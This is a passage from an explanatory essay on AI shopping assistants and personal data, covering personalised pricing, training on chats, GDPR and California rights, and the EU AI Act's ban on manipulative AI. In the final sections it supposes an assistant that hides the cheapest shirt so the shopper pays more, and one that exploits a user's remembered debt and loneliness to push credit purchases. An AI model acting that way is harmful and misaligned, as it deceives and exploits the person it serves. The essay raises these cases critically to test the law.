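The shop earns most by charging a typical visitor £60. But if the woman has told the assistant which club she supports and that she needs the shirt for Saturday's match, the shop earns more by charging her £75. She mentioned Saturday to make sure the shirt arrived in time. Her size has little effect on the price, unless the shop knows that mediums are nearly sold out elsewhere.

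Personal prices can also help some customers. *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, by Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra (2023), used a pricing experiment at an online recruitment company to estimate that personal prices would raise expected profit by 19% compared with the best single price. Customers as a group would lose, but more than 60% of them would pay less. These customers were businesses. In a shop, the people who lost would be those who had revealed the greatest need.

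There appears to be no published evidence that an assistant has raised a price because of a remembered preference. Prices do sometimes vary between shoppers, though. In December 2025 the advocacy groups Consumer Reports and Groundwork Collaborative had volunteers look up the same groceries on the delivery service Instacart at the same time, and the highest price for an item was up to 23% above the lowest. Instacart said these were random tests that used no personal data, and soon ended them. The case is not an example of personal pricing, but it does show how hard price differences are for shoppers to spot.

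In January 2026 Google introduced a trial that lets shops make special offers to people shopping in its AI Mode. After a consumer advocate warned about personalised prices, Google replied that it forbids shops to show higher prices on Google than on their own sites. Under that rule, the shop in the example above could still list the shirt at £75 for everybody and offer it for £60 only to people who seem undecided. The eager fan would then pay £15 more than they do, even though the shop hasn't raised its listed price.

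New York began enforcing its Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act in November 2025. The act requires a company that uses a customer's personal data to set a price by algorithm to display the sentence "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". The attorney general can seek up to $1,000 per violation. Exceptions include some subscription discounts and ride fares based on location. A federal judge rejected a retail trade group's claim that the notice violated its freedom of speech.

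The woman can't learn from the notice which data the shop used or whether she would otherwise have paid less. The notice also covers only the price of a product, not which products she is shown. If an assistant hides the cheapest suitable shirt and shows her one at £72, everyone who buys that shirt pays £72, so the shop may have nothing to disclose.

EU consumer law similarly requires online traders to tell a customer before she buys if they have used automated decision-making to personalise the price. They don't have to show her the ordinary price, which would be more useful.

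### Training new models on old chats

A company may also use conversations to train its next model. OpenAI does this in Europe on the basis of legitimate interests, and users can switch it off. In 2025 Anthropic began training on chats from personal accounts if users left the setting on, and extended how long it keeps those chats to five years.

An assistant is less likely to repeat the woman's size to her because of training than because of memory. Her chat would be one among millions, and a model usually learns general patterns from them, such as how people ask about shirts. But models can memorise unusual or often repeated text, and deleting a chat doesn't change a model already trained on it. Under its policy, OpenAI also doesn't have to delete chats that it has already unlinked from the user's account and kept to improve its models.

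People may also read the chats. Cox describes an earlier 404 Media report that contractors reviewed real users' ChatGPT prompts. For someone who has written about a miscarriage, having a stranger read her words is probably worse than having them slightly influence the next model. A product should therefore offer separate settings for memory and training, so that she can keep memory on without letting her chats be used for training.

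### Whether the company may use the size

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for each purpose it uses personal data for. The shop can use the woman's size to deliver the shirt because it needs the size to fulfil its contract with her. To remember her size for next season, it could ask for consent or rely on legitimate interests, which requires weighing its own interests against hers. The principle of purpose limitation restricts new uses, so the shop has to consider how closely the new purpose relates to the old one, what she would expect, how sensitive the data is and how the new use could affect her.

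Suggesting a medium in another shirt would probably be acceptable. Using her size to choose ads for diet pills is much harder to defend, since she gave it for a different reason and the ads could hurt her.

In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Meta couldn't justify personalised ads as necessary for running a social network, and that without users' consent, Meta's interest in selling them didn't outweigh users' interests. In October 2024 the Irish regulator fined LinkedIn €310 million for analysing users' behaviour and targeting ads without a valid legal basis. OpenAI's decision to ask Europeans for consent before personalising ads fits these decisions.

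The legal position of its generic ads is less certain. Unlike ads next to a newspaper article, which depend on what the publisher wrote, these ads depend on what the user wrote, which may include her budget, worries and plans. Courts haven't yet considered this much, but they may decide that a company can still rely on legitimate interests, particularly if it uses the chat once and stores no advertising profile.

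Meta has also faced pressure under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms. In December 2025 the European Commission announced that Facebook and Instagram users would be able to choose between fully personalised and less personalised ads (*Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads*, 2025).

Legitimate interests alone are never enough to justify using special-category data, such as health data. The company needs explicit consent or another of the exceptions listed in the GDPR. Unlike a shirt size, a stored note that the woman is probably pregnant is health data, even if the system worked it out from her shopping.

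The law is unsettled for situations between these two. The Court of Justice has interpreted health data broadly, ruling in 2024 that it includes orders for non-prescription medicines from an online pharmacy. In the Meta case, it held that sensitive information is protected whether or not it is correct and whether or not the company was looking for it. But the court hasn't said how strongly facts must suggest a health condition before they count as health data. In the earlier example, a larger size, no more wine and an upset stomach together gave a 55% chance of pregnancy. If a company stores all three facts but never infers that the woman is pregnant, treating them as health data would protect her, but the same reasoning could make almost any shopping history health data.

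A sensible test would depend on how the company uses the facts. It should need explicit consent to use the combination to select customers for maternity ads, whatever it calls the group, but not to filter shirts using only the size.

California's privacy law applies to larger businesses and relies more on letting people opt out. A company may generally collect a customer's shirt size without consent, but its use must be reasonably necessary and proportionate to the original purpose, or to another disclosed purpose that fits the customer's expectations. In July 2025 the health website Healthline agreed to pay $1.55 million after California's attorney general accused it of, among other things, sharing article titles that suggested a reader had a particular illness. The case resembles the IMDEA finding because a chat title can reveal at least as much as an article title.

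Californians can opt out of the sale of their data and of its sharing for ads based on their activity across different companies. This right would cover a shop that sends the woman's browsing data to OpenAI for ad targeting. It probably doesn't cover ads in ChatGPT that depend only on her conversations with ChatGPT, because no other company's data is involved. OpenAI's own switch therefore lets her limit this use of her conversations, which the legal right may not.

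California classes the contents of e-mails as sensitive information unless the company was the intended recipient, so the woman may be able to limit what an assistant does with a receipt it found in her inbox. This right matters if the assistant uses the receipt to build a profile of her, but adds little if it uses the receipt only to fetch her size when she asks.

A builder can include these limits in the provenance record by adding the permitted use, such as "medium; from an order on 14 August; for clothing suggestions only". The advertising software would then be unable to retrieve her size. This is more dependable than a policy that every team in the company has to remember.

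### What the company has to tell her

When a company collects data from someone, the GDPR requires it to explain why it wants the data, on what legal basis, who will receive the data and how long it will be kept. If the data came from elsewhere, the company must also identify the source, normally within a month. California requires businesses to give a similar notice when they collect information, including whether they sell or share it.

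A company can meet most of these duties in a privacy policy. Neither law generally requires it to display "I chose medium because you ordered it last August" next to a shirt, so the explanation that would help the woman most is largely voluntary. The EU's AI Act also requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious, but this duty doesn't cover where each preference came from.

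The rules fit inferences poorly. If an assistant concludes from the woman's questions that she is short of money, neither she nor a third party provided that conclusion. It's unclear whether the company has "collected" something new, which would require another notice, or has only processed what it already had. Its policy should at least tell her that it draws such conclusions and what it uses them for.

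If the note identifies the sister who wears a large, the company holds information about her and she has rights too, even though she never used the assistant. The company may avoid notifying her individually if that would take disproportionate effort, but it can't ignore her objection just because someone else supplied the size.

### What she can demand

The main rights apply to any stored preference. A legal right to deletion does not guarantee that companies carry it out properly.

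| The woman wants to | GDPR | California |
|---|---|---|
| See the data | A copy, plus any available information about its source | The specific information, including inferences |
| Correct it | The company must correct inaccurate data | The company must make commercially reasonable efforts |
| Delete it | Yes, for example if she withdraws consent, with some exceptions | Yes for information collected from her, with some exceptions |
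| Stop a use | Always for direct marketing, otherwise unless the company has compelling grounds | Opt out of sale and sharing, and limit some uses of sensitive information |
| Get an answer | Within one month, or three in complex cases | Within 45 days, or 90 if the company needs longer |

The right to learn the source of a recorded preference can help a person correct it. If the woman asks about "medium", a company that recorded the source has to tell her about the August order, and she can explain that the shirt was for her sister. But the company only has to provide available information. If it never recorded the source, it has little to tell her, so bad records can leave her worse off.

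California law is clearer than European law about people's right to see the guesses a business makes about them. It lists inferences used to build a profile of someone's preferences as personal information, and the state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that a business must disclose them on request, even if it generated them itself, though it needn't reveal the secret formula behind them. The right to deletion covers inferences less clearly, because it applies to information a business collected "from" the consumer, and a company could argue that it produced "probably wears medium" itself.

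The European Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were the candidate's personal data, which suggests that a company's opinion about someone's size is personal data too. In an earlier case, however, the court held that the legal analysis in an immigration file was not itself personal data, although the facts in it were. A shopper and a company could therefore disagree about which parts of a long internal assessment of her she may see. The right to move data to another company is narrower. It covers what she provided, which European regulators interpret as including her recorded orders but not the conclusions drawn from them.

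A guess is also harder to correct when it is recorded as a probability. "She wears a medium" is false if she wears a large, but the company could insist that "there is a 70% chance that she wears a medium" is accurate, since it may have been a fair estimate from the orders on file. That doesn't help the woman if the assistant keeps offering her mediums. Once she has given her real size, the company should replace the estimate, or at least stop acting on it.

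Her rights over a trained model are also uncertain. A California amendment in force since January 2025 clarifies that personal information can exist in an AI system capable of producing it. This strengthens the argument that her rights extend to the model, but the amendment doesn't explain how a company should remove her size from billions of parameters. In Europe, the data protection authorities jointly advised in December 2024 that a company may be able to rely on legitimate interests for training if it passes the usual balancing test. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing this into the GDPR and adding an unconditional right to object.

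California has also adopted rules that give people rights over automated decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, credit and health care. Companies' main duties under the rules start in January 2027. The list of covered decisions doesn't include choosing a football shirt or an ad.

### The European ban on manipulative AI

The AI Act bans some kinds of influence, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The ban has applied since February 2025. It covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The technique must lead someone to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and it must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A second ban covers systems that exploit someone's age, disability or social or economic situation, if significant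 harm is likely.

This ban is in one respect broader than Susser and colleagues' account of manipulation, because it covers techniques that have the effect of distorting someone's behaviour, even if nobody intended that. But it is much narrower in practice because it requires significant harm. An assistant that silently filters for medium isn't banned. One that hides the £60 shirt so that the woman pays £72 probably isn't banned either, because a £12 loss is hardly significant, although ordinary consumer law may forbid the deception.

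A stronger case would be an assistant that knows from old chats that a user is in debt and lonely, and steers her into buying on credit late at night, month after month. The Act's introductory text mentions harms that build up over time, so a regulator could add the purchases together. No court appears to have decided how large the total must be or how to prove that the profile caused it.
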